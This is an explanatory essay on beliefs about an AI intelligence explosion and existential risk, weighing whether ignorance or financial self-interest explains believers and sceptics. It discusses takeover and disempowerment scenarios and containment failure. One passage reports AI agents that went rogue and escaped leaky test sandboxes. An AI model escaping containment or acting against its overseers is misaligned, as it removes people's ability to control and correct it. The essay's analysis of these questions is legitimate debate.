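# Who believes in the singularity and AI doom, and whether ignorance or self-interest explains it

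## The beliefs in dispute and the ways they are explained away

Some scientists, company heads and writers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to improve itself at an explosive rate. Some expect it to kill everyone or permanently take power from humans, and a fair number expect this within a few decades. Others find these ideas absurd. Much of the dispute is about the believers themselves. Critics say that they do not understand the technology, that they profit from fear, or that they belong to something close to a religion. These explanations are hard to judge until it is clear which belief they are meant to explain. There are at least three such beliefs, and someone who holds one often rejects another.

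### An explosion, a catastrophe and a date

An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems design better AI systems, each generation faster than the last, until progress no longer needs humans. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, traces the argument to the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore build a better machine than people can, which could in turn build a better one. Chalmers restated this in three steps: human-level AI will arrive, AI more intelligent than any human will follow, and AI will then reach a level as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build others,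 such as a war or a deliberate ban.

A sceptic can accept the first two steps but reject the last, because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of how people on both sides reason about technological change, cites an economists' estimate that research productivity halves roughly every 13 years. For the explosion to happen, the machines' skill at research would have to grow faster than the difficulty of research.

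Chalmers distinguishes a "speed explosion" from an intelligence explosion. If each generation of machines needs two years of its own working time to build the next, and the next runs twice as fast, the generations take two years, one year, six months and so on. The total approaches four years, by which time there would have been infinitely many generations. Chalmers grants that physics rules out the infinity, but he doubts that human brains are anywhere near the physical limit. The "singularity" is the point after which such progress makes the future unpredictable, though people often use the word loosely for the intelligence explosion itself.

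The loose usage obscures real disagreements. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) complained that people were mixing up three schools: one that extrapolates smooth curves of technological change, one that holds the future beyond superhuman intelligence to be unknowable, and one that expects Good's feedback loop. The mild forms of these views support each other, but the strong forms conflict, since nobody can both predict the events of 2099 from a curve and hold that a superhuman mind will make them unforeseeable. More recently, the research group Forethought has classified intelligence explosions by what the machines automate. A loop in AI software has the shortest delays because it waits only for new models to be trained, while a loop that includes chip production has to wait for new factories.

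The second claim is that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. People in the field often state their probability of this as a "p(doom)", which means little unless one knows which event they have in mind and over how many years. In this report, "the concerned" are those who take the risk seriously, and "the sceptics" are those who do not.

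In *The Singularity: Overview and Framework*, an essay on his philosophy blog, Danaher (2012) listed three things a pessimist must believe, besides an intelligence explosion, to expect catastrophe: that superhuman machines would very probably have goals opposed to human ones, that people cannot avoid creating them, and that nobody could contain them. Someone who rejects the first belief can expect something like utopia. Someone who accepts it but thinks researchers can steer development towards friendly machines has grounds for cautious optimism. Danaher also thought the pessimist's case did not need a full explosion, because machines somewhat above human level could do much of the same damage. He put the probability of such machines arriving at about 0.75 and thought hostile goals more likely than not. He gave no date because he thought the problem deserved thought whether the machines were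 a decade or a thousand years away.

Timing is a third claim, and people hold the three in most combinations. Chalmers argued for an explosion and named both the end of disease and the end of the human race among its possible results, but in 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. The inventor Ray Kurzweil holds nearly the reverse combination. He expects human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity around 2045, according to a 2024 profile in TIME, and he sees no risk so far that would "doom humanity". (His singularity is a merger of people with machines, which differs from Good's.) He still sees some danger. In a 2017 interview with Fortune, he counted AI among "potentially existential risks", and David Honigmann, reviewing Kurzweil's 2024 book for *The Spectator*, wrote that it lists rogue AI as a threat but is cautiously optimistic overall.

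Some researchers argue that AI could cause catastrophe without an intelligence explosion. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well largely because they need people to run them. In their account, once AI does the work more cheaply, firms that keep humans in charge lose to competitors that don't. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens, and the companies that gain can spend their wealth on shaping policy and opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse. Humans end up unable to command resources, and perhaps unable to feed themselves, even if no AI plots against them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they still assume uninterrupted technical progress, though they don't require sudden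 leaps.

The oldest example of the fear comes from the novelist Samuel Butler, who warned in 1863 that machines would "in the course of ages" make humans the inferior race, and called for the destruction of every machine. He held this fear without predicting an intelligence explosion or giving a date.

### From a mailing list to the United Nations

Luke Muehlhauser's timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (posted as lukeprog, 2012) opens with Butler's warning and shows how early the main ideas appeared. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1959, Good described an explosion that might end in utopia or in extermination, depending on whether the machines aimed to serve human beings.

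Good's better-known 1965 essay, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (also listed as Good, 1966), opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In its most famous sentence, Good calls the machine the last invention that people need ever make. Chalmers and Danaher both end the quotation there. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, includes the rest of the sentence, where Good adds the condition that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

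Vinge held all three claims. At a NASA-sponsored symposium, he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought competition would make it impossible to prevent, and he listed human extinction as one possible result. The audience for these ideas was small, and much of it was on the extropians mailing list, which began in 1991. According to lukeprog, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom worked through ideas there that they later published. In 1996 Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, an estimate he later dropped. His Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took a more sombre view. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Kurzweil's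 *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought the optimistic version to a mass readership.

In 2009 a panel of the main American association of AI researchers reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over AI systems. A year later, Chalmers said that people had mostly discussed the subject outside universities, and guessed that academics had avoided it because it seemed speculative.

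Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) changed the tone by rejecting the extrapolations of Vinge and Kurzweil and relying on surveys of experts. From these, Bostrom concluded that human-level machine intelligence was likely by the middle of the century. Fisher and Severini list Sam Altman of OpenAI, Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Peter Thiel among those who endorsed the book. Kurzweil's earlier books had already inspired people to work on AI, including, according to TIME, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Jan Leike, a leading researcher at Anthropic.

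In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to start the AI boom of the 2010s and who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. Less than two weeks after the statement appeared, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, cited it when he called for global governance of AI. Pollsters now ask the general public about the risk of extinction from AI.

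People at the frontier companies, which train the most capable models, now routinely discuss an intelligence explosion. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from these companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them placed the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They agreed that recursive improvement was possible but disagreed about when it would come. The interviewers invited 182 people, chosen partly because they had published on the subject or been recommended by earlier interviewees, so the count of 20 is weak evidence of what the profession at large believes.

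### Ignorance, interest and faith

A debunking explanation accounts for why people hold a belief without appealing to its truth, and is offered as a reason to doubt it. Fisher and Severini report that Hinton once attributed the gap between optimists and pessimists to temperament and said he was "mildly depressed". That explains his worry without reference to any fact about AI, but it is not a debunking explanation, because he did not treat it as a reason to stop worrying. He signed the statement on extinction in the same year.

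Most attempts to explain away concern about AI are one of three types, and all three are also used against sceptics. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) makes the fullest case against the sceptics. Its author, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, is an AI safety researcher, meaning that his main work is preventing harm from advanced AI.

The simplest charge against believers is ignorance. Yampolskiy quotes critics who say that only a person "unable to understand the nature of human intelligence" could imagine a computer with more wisdom than people have. He in turn writes that many commentators seem completely unaware of the literature on AI risk, and that even an accomplished AI researcher may know no more about safety than a cement expert knows about where to put the emergency exits.

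Another explanation is self-interest. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that some of those who warn about AI are "self-interested opportunists", chief executives who would earn more if regulation shut out start-ups and open-source rivals. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes the rules to serve its own members. Yampolskiy sees the conflict of interest among those who play down the risk, researchers and executives whose salaries, reputations and stock options depend on unobstructed development, and he compares their assurances with those of the tobacco companies. Both explanations are plausible up to a point, but some of the same companies appear in both, so knowing that a speaker works for one of them isn't enough to tell whether the financial incentive is to warn about AI or to play down the risk.

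The last family of explanations appeals to faith or community. A blog post on Scientific American's site, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, presents Yudkowsky and a geneticist who believes that Jesus rose from the dead as two smart people with preposterous beliefs. Yudkowsky had already parodied this reaction in 2007, in a mock definition of the singularity that ends by calling it "geek religion". Yampolskiy explains the sceptics in a similar way. He thinks members of organised scepticism are professionally inclined to doubt everything, and he names Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society. But Shermer had argued that doomsday scenarios need a long chain of conditions, and that a failure at any link cancels the doom. Danaher's list of what the pessimist must believe makes much the same point, and Shermer's membership of a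 society doesn't answer it.

Anyone can use these explanations against either side, so having one available proves very little. Each has to be tested against three separate questions, and Andreessen's charge shows that the answers can differ.

If most people who are concerned about AI own no shares in an AI company, financial self-interest explains the beliefs of only a few executives. Surveys and polls can help show who holds these beliefs, though they are subject to non-response bias, which occurs when the people who answer differ in opinion from those who don't.

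An executive may fear AI because he profits from the fear, or he may have joined the company because he already feared AI. The second case is a selection effect, a pattern caused by how people entered a group rather than by what the group did to them. Fisher and Severini suspect something similar in the polls behind *Superintelligence*, where about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run.

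Concluding that a belief is false from its origin alone is the genetic fallacy. But the origin can be a reason to give a believer's word less weight, if it would have produced the same belief whether or not AI was dangerous.

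## The view that believers do not understand the technology

People building AI systems accused believers of ignorance most forcefully. Andrew Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before he became chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. He told Splinter, in *The case against killer robots*, that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said Mars might have colonies in a few hundred years, with people dying of pollution, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

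Ng, speaking for "those of us shipping AI technology", pointed out that translation programs had processed nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world and still translated much worse than people who had seen a small fraction of it. He concluded that human learning works very differently and that human-level AI would need new algorithms. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, he added that fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to waste resources on "a phantom". But at a conference covered by Fortune (2016), he said he had no objection to committees that studied the risk, as long as he didn't have to sit on one.

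In July 2017 Elon Musk called AI the biggest risk facing civilisation. According to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had run a large AI laboratory at MIT, replied that people who gave such warnings "share a common thread: they don't work in artificial intelligence themselves". He said those who did work in the field knew how hard it was to get anything to work as a product.

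That September Brooks (2017) published an essay on seven errors that lead people to mispredict AI. One is to infer competence from performance. A person who says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park can also say whether a Frisbee is edible, so people assume the same of a program that produces the same caption. The captioning programs of 2017 could not answer any questions. Another error is to assume that growth will stay exponential because it has been so far. The storage on a $400 iPod doubled every year from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. At that rate it would have reached about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017. The best iPod that year had 128, because customers stopped asking for more once the device could hold a whole music collection.

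Brooks calls a third error "imagining magic". In his example, Isaac Newton could not have guessed that an iPhone needs recharging. Nobody knows the limits of a technology that is far enough beyond today's, so claims about it cannot be refuted. When Brooks doubted that superhuman AI was worth fearing, people told him that he did not understand how powerful it would be. He replies in the essay that this "is not an argument."

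In a 2017 essay on AI policy, the law professor Ryan Calo set out the reasoning that connects these complaints to the believers. The famous warnings came from a physicist (Stephen Hawking), a philosopher (Nick Bostrom) and an entrepreneur (Musk). Researchers who work with AI methods see no way for those methods to lead to the full intelligence of even "a lower mammal". Calo writes that some people think this explains why the alarm comes "almost exclusively" from those who "lack work experience in the field". An earlier draft, quoted in The Irish Times' *Sorry Elon Musk, machines will not win* (2017), went further and said they had no "formal training in the field".

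Calo acknowledges exceptions. He names Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist at Berkeley, in a footnote as one of a "handful" of worried AI experts, and he mentions events at which established computer scientists held some version of the doomsday view. Calo is a lawyer reporting what specialists believe, so the argument depends on whether he is right about how few of them are worried.

This view also depends on inferring the limits of future systems from those of present ones, and the builders were less sure of that inference than their jokes suggested. Ng wrote in the same answer that everyone hoped for a breakthrough and "none of us can predict when there will be one". Brooks wrote that nobody had foreseen the success of deep learning. If breakthroughs are that unpredictable, a builder can know that today's methods fall short without knowing whether better ones are five or five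 hundred years away.

Brooks's essay is also hard to reconcile with what he had said in July, because some of the people he criticizes in it worked in AI. He attributes the errors to "many AI researchers and AI pundits", and he traces the worry about machines with the wrong goals to well-known researchers who promoted an interesting problem as an urgent one.

### A poll about dates

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed fellows of the AAAI, whose panel had reported scepticism in 2009. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the AAAI sent his anonymous survey to 193 fellows, a title for researchers with a long record of significant work. The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

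Eighty fellows, or 41 per cent, replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent more than 25 years and 25 per cent "never". Etzioni presented this as evidence that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

Russell was one of the 54 people who had answered "more than 25 years". He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that Etzioni had asked about timing, not danger, and that he had declared 25 years beyond the foreseeable horizon and inferred that anyone who gave a later date was unworried. By that logic, they wrote, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They added that Bostrom had asked about danger in his survey of highly cited AI researchers, and that more than half of those who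 replied gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity.

Dafoe and Russell are right about what the question measured, since a fellow who expected a lethal superintelligence in 2045 would have ticked the same box as one who expected a harmless one in 2500. For the same reason, their joke that Etzioni could have reported that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligence inevitable doesn't support the view that it will arrive soon. The poll is decent evidence that few senior researchers in 2016 expected superintelligence within a generation, though 113 of the fellows did not answer. Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but maintained that his data were valuable.

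The two sides were closer than the headlines implied. Etzioni told Inverse that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" on a scale of 50 or 100 years, and Ng accepted that some AI might turn evil in the distant future. They differed from Russell mainly on whether a danger that far off deserves work now. In a later survey of sceptical arguments, Yampolskiy and Vemir Ambartsoumean quote a reply to Ng's analogy. According to the reply, nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, but many people are already spending heavily on more capable AI, so a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

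### When the builders worried too

Some people in the field have always worried about AI. The Slate Star Codex post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* responded to one sceptic's list of unworried experts by listing prominent AI researchers who had made strong statements about extreme risk or a near-term singularity. One could still call these researchers a minority with unusual interests.

This view became much harder to defend when Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio publicly stated their concern, as Asterisk's *Why Worry?* recounts. The two had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun for work on neural networks. LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, called the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", according to the headline of Taylor (2023), *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. Three people with much the same technical achievement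 had reached opposite conclusions, so a lack of technical knowledge can't explain their disagreement. It may still explain the fears of many people who know less than they do. Hinton and Bengio could also be wrong for some other reason.

The sceptics have since adapted the charge to believers who build AI. LeCun says they misjudge what they have built. The Decoder quotes him calling Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, "deluded about the dangers and power of current AI systems". He used "deluded" again in an October 2026 interview, reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). His criticism rests on a technical disagreement. In September 2026 he told an audience in Paris that large language models, the kind of system that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM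 ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (Alliancy, 2026). He instead proposes models that learn an internal representation of the physical world.

Other AI builders also disagree about this. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said current systems were "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence, while executives at OpenAI and Anthropic said their models would soon rival human intelligence (Fortune, 2026). Anyone who defers to AI builders therefore has to choose which ones to believe.

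LeCun took the same view of several recent incidents in which AI agents went rogue. He blamed leaky sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain software during tests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. That may well be how the agents got out. But Danaher's list of what a pessimist has to believe includes the claim that people will fail to contain dangerous machines, and a leaky sandbox is a failure of containment. A sceptic can treat the leak as a problem that engineers can fix, but it is also a small example of what the pessimist fears.

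A more careful version of the charge is that some believers make claims beyond their expertise. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic for about three years in all, said on television that the human species might not be here in five years. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, defended Coxon in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) against people who called him an entry-level employee. Marcus thought Coxon was well placed to say what people inside the companies believe, but that some of his other claims were "out of his expertise".

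LeCun draws a similar boundary on jobs. In Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’* (2026), he says that Amodei "knows absolutely nothing" about how technological revolutions affect the labour market, and in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) he refers people to economists instead. This is sensible, but it considerably weakens the original argument. If building AI does not qualify someone to predict its effect on employment, it is hard to see why it should qualify them to predict whether AI will end in catastrophe, which also depends on what governments, companies and criminals do with it.

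Some sceptics make no claim about what believers know. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, comparable to electricity or the internet, and rejects utopian and dystopian views that treat it like a separate species. A believer can understand every technical detail and still disagree with this position, so accusing believers of ignorance does not strengthen the case for it.

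### Sceptics who have not read the arguments

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for experts passing judgement in a field where they lack expertise. People worried about AI risk accuse eminent AI researchers of this. Yampolskiy lists his comparison with the cement expert under "wrong experts" in his catalogue of the causes of scepticism. Under "non-experts", he complains that people who would ignore a lawyer's opinion on cancer treatment listen to psychologists and web developers on AI risk. He concedes that non-experts speak up on both sides.

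His most useful category is the sceptic who has met only a weak version of the argument. Ng said that most people he talked to did not think the field was on the path to sentience, and that he saw no way for his software to "turn evil". Calo reports LeCun's remark that computers do not have testosterone. These are good answers to the fear that a machine will wake up and hate people. Dafoe and Russell describe a different danger, which requires neither malice nor consciousness: people give a badly specified goal to a system that outperforms them, and then cannot undo the result. Norbert Wiener had stated this problem in 1960, so a researcher who answers only the first fear has missed much of the literature.

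Brooks and Calo both distinguish a hostile machine from one that pursues a badly chosen goal, and both reject the second scenario on its merits. Brooks argues that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would have to understand that it was causing problems for people. People worried about AI answer that the machine might understand this and carry on, because understanding an objection is different from having a reason to act on it. Brooks may have the weaker argument, but he understands the view he is rejecting. Yampolskiy himself notes that Etzioni was an early leader in AI safety, so unfamiliarity is an odd explanation of Etzioni's views too.

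The opposite charge, that sceptics are the ignorant ones, also has a weakness. Yampolskiy and Ambartsoumean write in their survey that the lack of urgency "simply lies in a lack of education". Yampolskiy defines sceptics as people who doubt the "scientific consensus of the AI Safety community", but people mostly join that community because they already take the risk seriously, so its agreement is partly a selection effect. A critic of astrology can likewise complain that astrologers know little astronomy, and an astrologer can reply that the critic has never studied the charts. Which of them is ignorant depends on which body of knowledge is correct, and the two sides of the AI debate disagree about the same question.

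### Expertise about machines that do not exist

Yampolskiy admits that evidence about superintelligent systems is weaker than evidence about present ones, because nobody can test a machine that hasn't been built. So no one is an expert on such machines in the way that an oncologist is an expert on cancer. But different people know something about different parts of the question. Machine-learning researchers know best how current systems fail, security specialists know how often containment breaks, and economists and political scientists know something about how firms and states behave under competition. Estimating the chance of catastrophe requires combining all of this knowledge, and few people have training in more than one or two of these fields.

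Eminence in a field does not make a scientist good at predicting when advances will come. Dafoe and Russell cite the nuclear physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived the neutron chain reaction. The example shows only that great experts can be badly wrong about what is impossible, and experts also make the opposite mistake. LeCun told Axios that AI researchers have a long history of expecting machines to overtake humans too soon. If he is right, their training has given them little skill at this kind of forecast, which is a reason to discount confident dates from any of them, including LeCun.

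A record of predictions is better evidence of understanding than a job title, and both sides have made predictions. In 2017 Brooks wrote that no program could understand a one-page computer program as well as a student after a month of classes, which he took as a sign of how far away self-improving AI was. This is no longer true of AI. Park (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, reported from Seoul in October 2026 that even LeCun makes an exception for mathematics and software when he says that current AI merely reproduces accumulated human knowledge. On the other side, the singularity that Yudkowsky predicted for 2021 did not happen, and Amodei's forecast at Davos that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year reaches its deadline in January 2027.

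Etzioni said in advance what would change his mind. His warning signs included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and programs that formulate their own learning problems, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni*.

Such records test what people know about the technology, but the two charges of ignorance are about why people believe what they do. If alarm comes from not understanding the technology, AI researchers should worry less than the general public, those who train the largest models should worry least, and people who learn how the systems work should become calmer. If scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments, unworried researchers should be less familiar with the literature on risk than equally skilled colleagues who worry, and reading it should make them more worried. Severin Field's survey of AI experts offers evidence on familiarity,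 and some forecasting studies offer evidence on persuasion. A correlation alone would not establish the cause, since people who are already worried are more likely to read about risk, and people who think AI is harmless are more willing to build it. Following the same people before and after they learn something new would give better evidence of the cause.

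## The view that warnings of doom serve the people who give them

An executive can understand AI well and still have reasons to exaggerate its dangers. Critics on the left and the right both say the heads of AI companies exaggerate, but they disagree about why. The exaggeration might win customers, shut out competitors, draw attention away from harm that AI already does, or keep researchers and campaigners in work. Evidence for one of these explanations can count against another.

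### Who gains and how

The charge that warnings of doom are advertising assumes people will infer that a dangerous product must be powerful. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson makes this charge in The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*. In 2019 OpenAI said its language model GPT-2 was too dangerous for general release. It later released the model, and the main result was more curiosity about what OpenAI was building. Olson suspects Anthropic of something similar in April 2026, when it restricted its Mythos model to a few vetted companies while preparing to go public. She concedes that outsiders could not tell how much of the warning was exaggeration.

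Critics can do some of this advertising for free. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the term "criti-hype" for the work of critics who accept a company's inflated claims about its technology but call the technology frightening instead of wonderful. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna apply the same complaint to warnings of extinction in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They think people who predict doom and people who predict abundance both overestimate what the software can do.

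Investors also hear these warnings, and Amodei's warning about jobs describes much the same future as Anthropic's sales pitch to them. According to Transformer's *Think people hate AI now wait until it takes their jobs*, Anthropic planned to tell Wall Street that its products had a potential market of more than $30 trillion, based on all the paid work its models might capture. Amodei has warned that AI could wipe out half of entry-level office jobs within five years.

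But danger only helps sell a product if customers expect to control it. A security team might pay a lot for a model that finds unknown flaws in software, and nothing for one that ignores instructions. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI "czar" and is Anthropic's most persistent critic, wrote in a post quoted by Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) that the market already punishes models that behave unpredictably. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. That description is unlikely to help sell office software. Advertising therefore explains warnings about jobs and hacking better than it explains warnings about losing control.

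The charge of regulatory capture doesn't depend on that distinction, because any kind of fear can lead to a law. In his 2023 essay, Andreessen borrowed the phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists" from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists supported bans on selling alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported the same bans because the bans removed their legal competitors. Andreessen cast some AI executives as the bootleggers. Ng made a similar accusation that October. He told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies would rather not compete with open-source models and were using fear of extinction to lobby against those models.

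Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) explains how the rules would favour large companies. An audit costs roughly the same for any company, while legal liability grows with the damage a product does. A $5 million audit would take less than 0.01 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue, which was about $65 billion in August 2026, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million. In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that the leading companies slow down together and let outside evaluators work in their offices. The Townhall column treats it as significant that the essay asks for third-party audits and doesn't mention product liability.

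Writers on the left share the suspicion but draw a different conclusion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying no regulation is needed, and warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of tech executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei's proposals are too weak. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. His complaint implies a stronger regulator, which Sacks would call regulatory capture.

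The wish for an AI industry of a few large companies may have come from government officials rather than the companies. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) reports Andreessen's claim that officials in the Biden administration told him AI would be "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government". Only Andreessen's word supports this, but if he is right, some officials wanted a concentrated industry for reasons of their own.

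A third charge is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In March 2023, after a widely signed open letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues published a reply. They objected that the letter dwelt on hypothetical dangers and neglected exploited workers, stolen data, synthetic media and the growing power of a few companies. Those companies gain if concern about extinction leaves legislators less time for copyright or working conditions, even if nobody intends this.

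Olson suggests a narrower version, in which OpenAI uses grand policy proposals to deflect attention from its management problems and its losses. But she also reports that Altman, who spoke of existential risk in 2023, had moved on to job losses and cyberattacks by 2026. A company that wanted people to ignore the present would be unlikely to choose unemployment as its new subject. The distraction charge also assumes that concern about one harm reduces concern about another, an assumption researchers have tested in experiments.

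The last mechanism concerns careers and grants. Andreessen wrote that some experts on AI risk are paid to be "doomers", and an organisation founded to prevent a catastrophe does lose its purpose if none is coming. A Townhall column says the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs the giving of Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn, supports groups run by the first three people to publicise Jacob Coxon's resignation. Wilcox (2026) writes in The Blaze that Dustin Moskovitz, another early backer of Anthropic, helps fund a centre that places journalists in newsrooms. METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, would gain work and influence if the law required outside evaluators.

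These links show that people concerned about AI and Anthropic's investors overlap, but the concern may have come first. A rich person who already fears AI might invest in the company he thinks most careful and also pay for campaigns about the danger. Warning about AI also isn't the best-paid option for an expert who cares about it. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, reports that the median American professor of philosophy, politics or economics earns between $80,000 and $124,000, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Hashim worries that outside critics who take such jobs will have less reason to keep the companies honest, and may not notice the change in themselves. If so, ambition could make people quieter about the risk.

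### Lying, bias and amplification

A warning can benefit the person who gives it, whether or not they believe it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, summarises Sacks's position as the claim that talk of AI safety is "a mere commercial tactic". If that is right, the executives are lying. Albergotti thinks Clark and Amodei are not, citing his many years of weighing what companies say. That is only a reporter's judgement of character, but Sacks doesn't consistently accuse them of lying either. In a May 2025 podcast quoted by Freedom Bunker, he called mass unemployment and uncontrollable superintelligence "legitimate things to worry about", but said people were exaggerating them far beyond the evidence and suspected an agenda. In September 2026 he told Amodei and Altman to stop pretending that their motives were "purely altruistic", which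 allows that they are partly altruistic.

A sincere person can also be biased by interest. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that even the kindest people are self-interested at some level. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but thinks his morals and interests can't be aligned, and notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares. The company went public in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Amodei believes that AI is dangerous and that Anthropic is the most responsible company building it. The second belief is convenient for him because it makes the danger a reason for Anthropic to keep building.

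Self-interest can also bias people towards reassurance. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi, a blogger who thinks Anthropic's precautions are woefully inadequate, argues that Amodei has to believe good engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small, because nothing else would justify his company's strategy. Amodei's job gives him equally good reasons to say that AI is dangerous enough to need Anthropic and that the danger is too small to justify stopping the company.

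In the third version, the speaker is sincere and other people spread the message because it pays. Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers fit this version, since the preachers were sincere. Newcomer's *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark* makes the related argument that Anthropic's calls for regulation are good marketing because they are sincere. They help it recruit researchers who share the worry, and the companies compete most for skilled researchers. On this view, money explains why the public hears the warning so often, but not why anyone believes it.

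How much a listener should discount the warnings depends on which version of this view is true. If the speaker is lying, the warning has no value as testimony. If the speaker is biased, it has some value, but less than it would from an impartial speaker. If others have merely amplified a sincere speaker, the warning keeps its value, but the repetition adds no evidence. Critics often offer evidence of bias or amplification and then treat the warning as a lie.

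### What Amodei and Sacks said to each other

Sacks made his best-known accusation in October 2025, in response to Clark's essay about the creature. He said Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly to blame for a frenzy of state regulation that hurt start-ups (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). A week later Amodei published a statement stressing how much Anthropic agreed with the Trump administration (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official*, 2025).

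The dispute resumed in August 2026 on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’* reports that the investor Gavin Baker claimed, citing people he trusted, that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's head of communications called this "complete and utter nonsense". Baker also blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI, and Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture.

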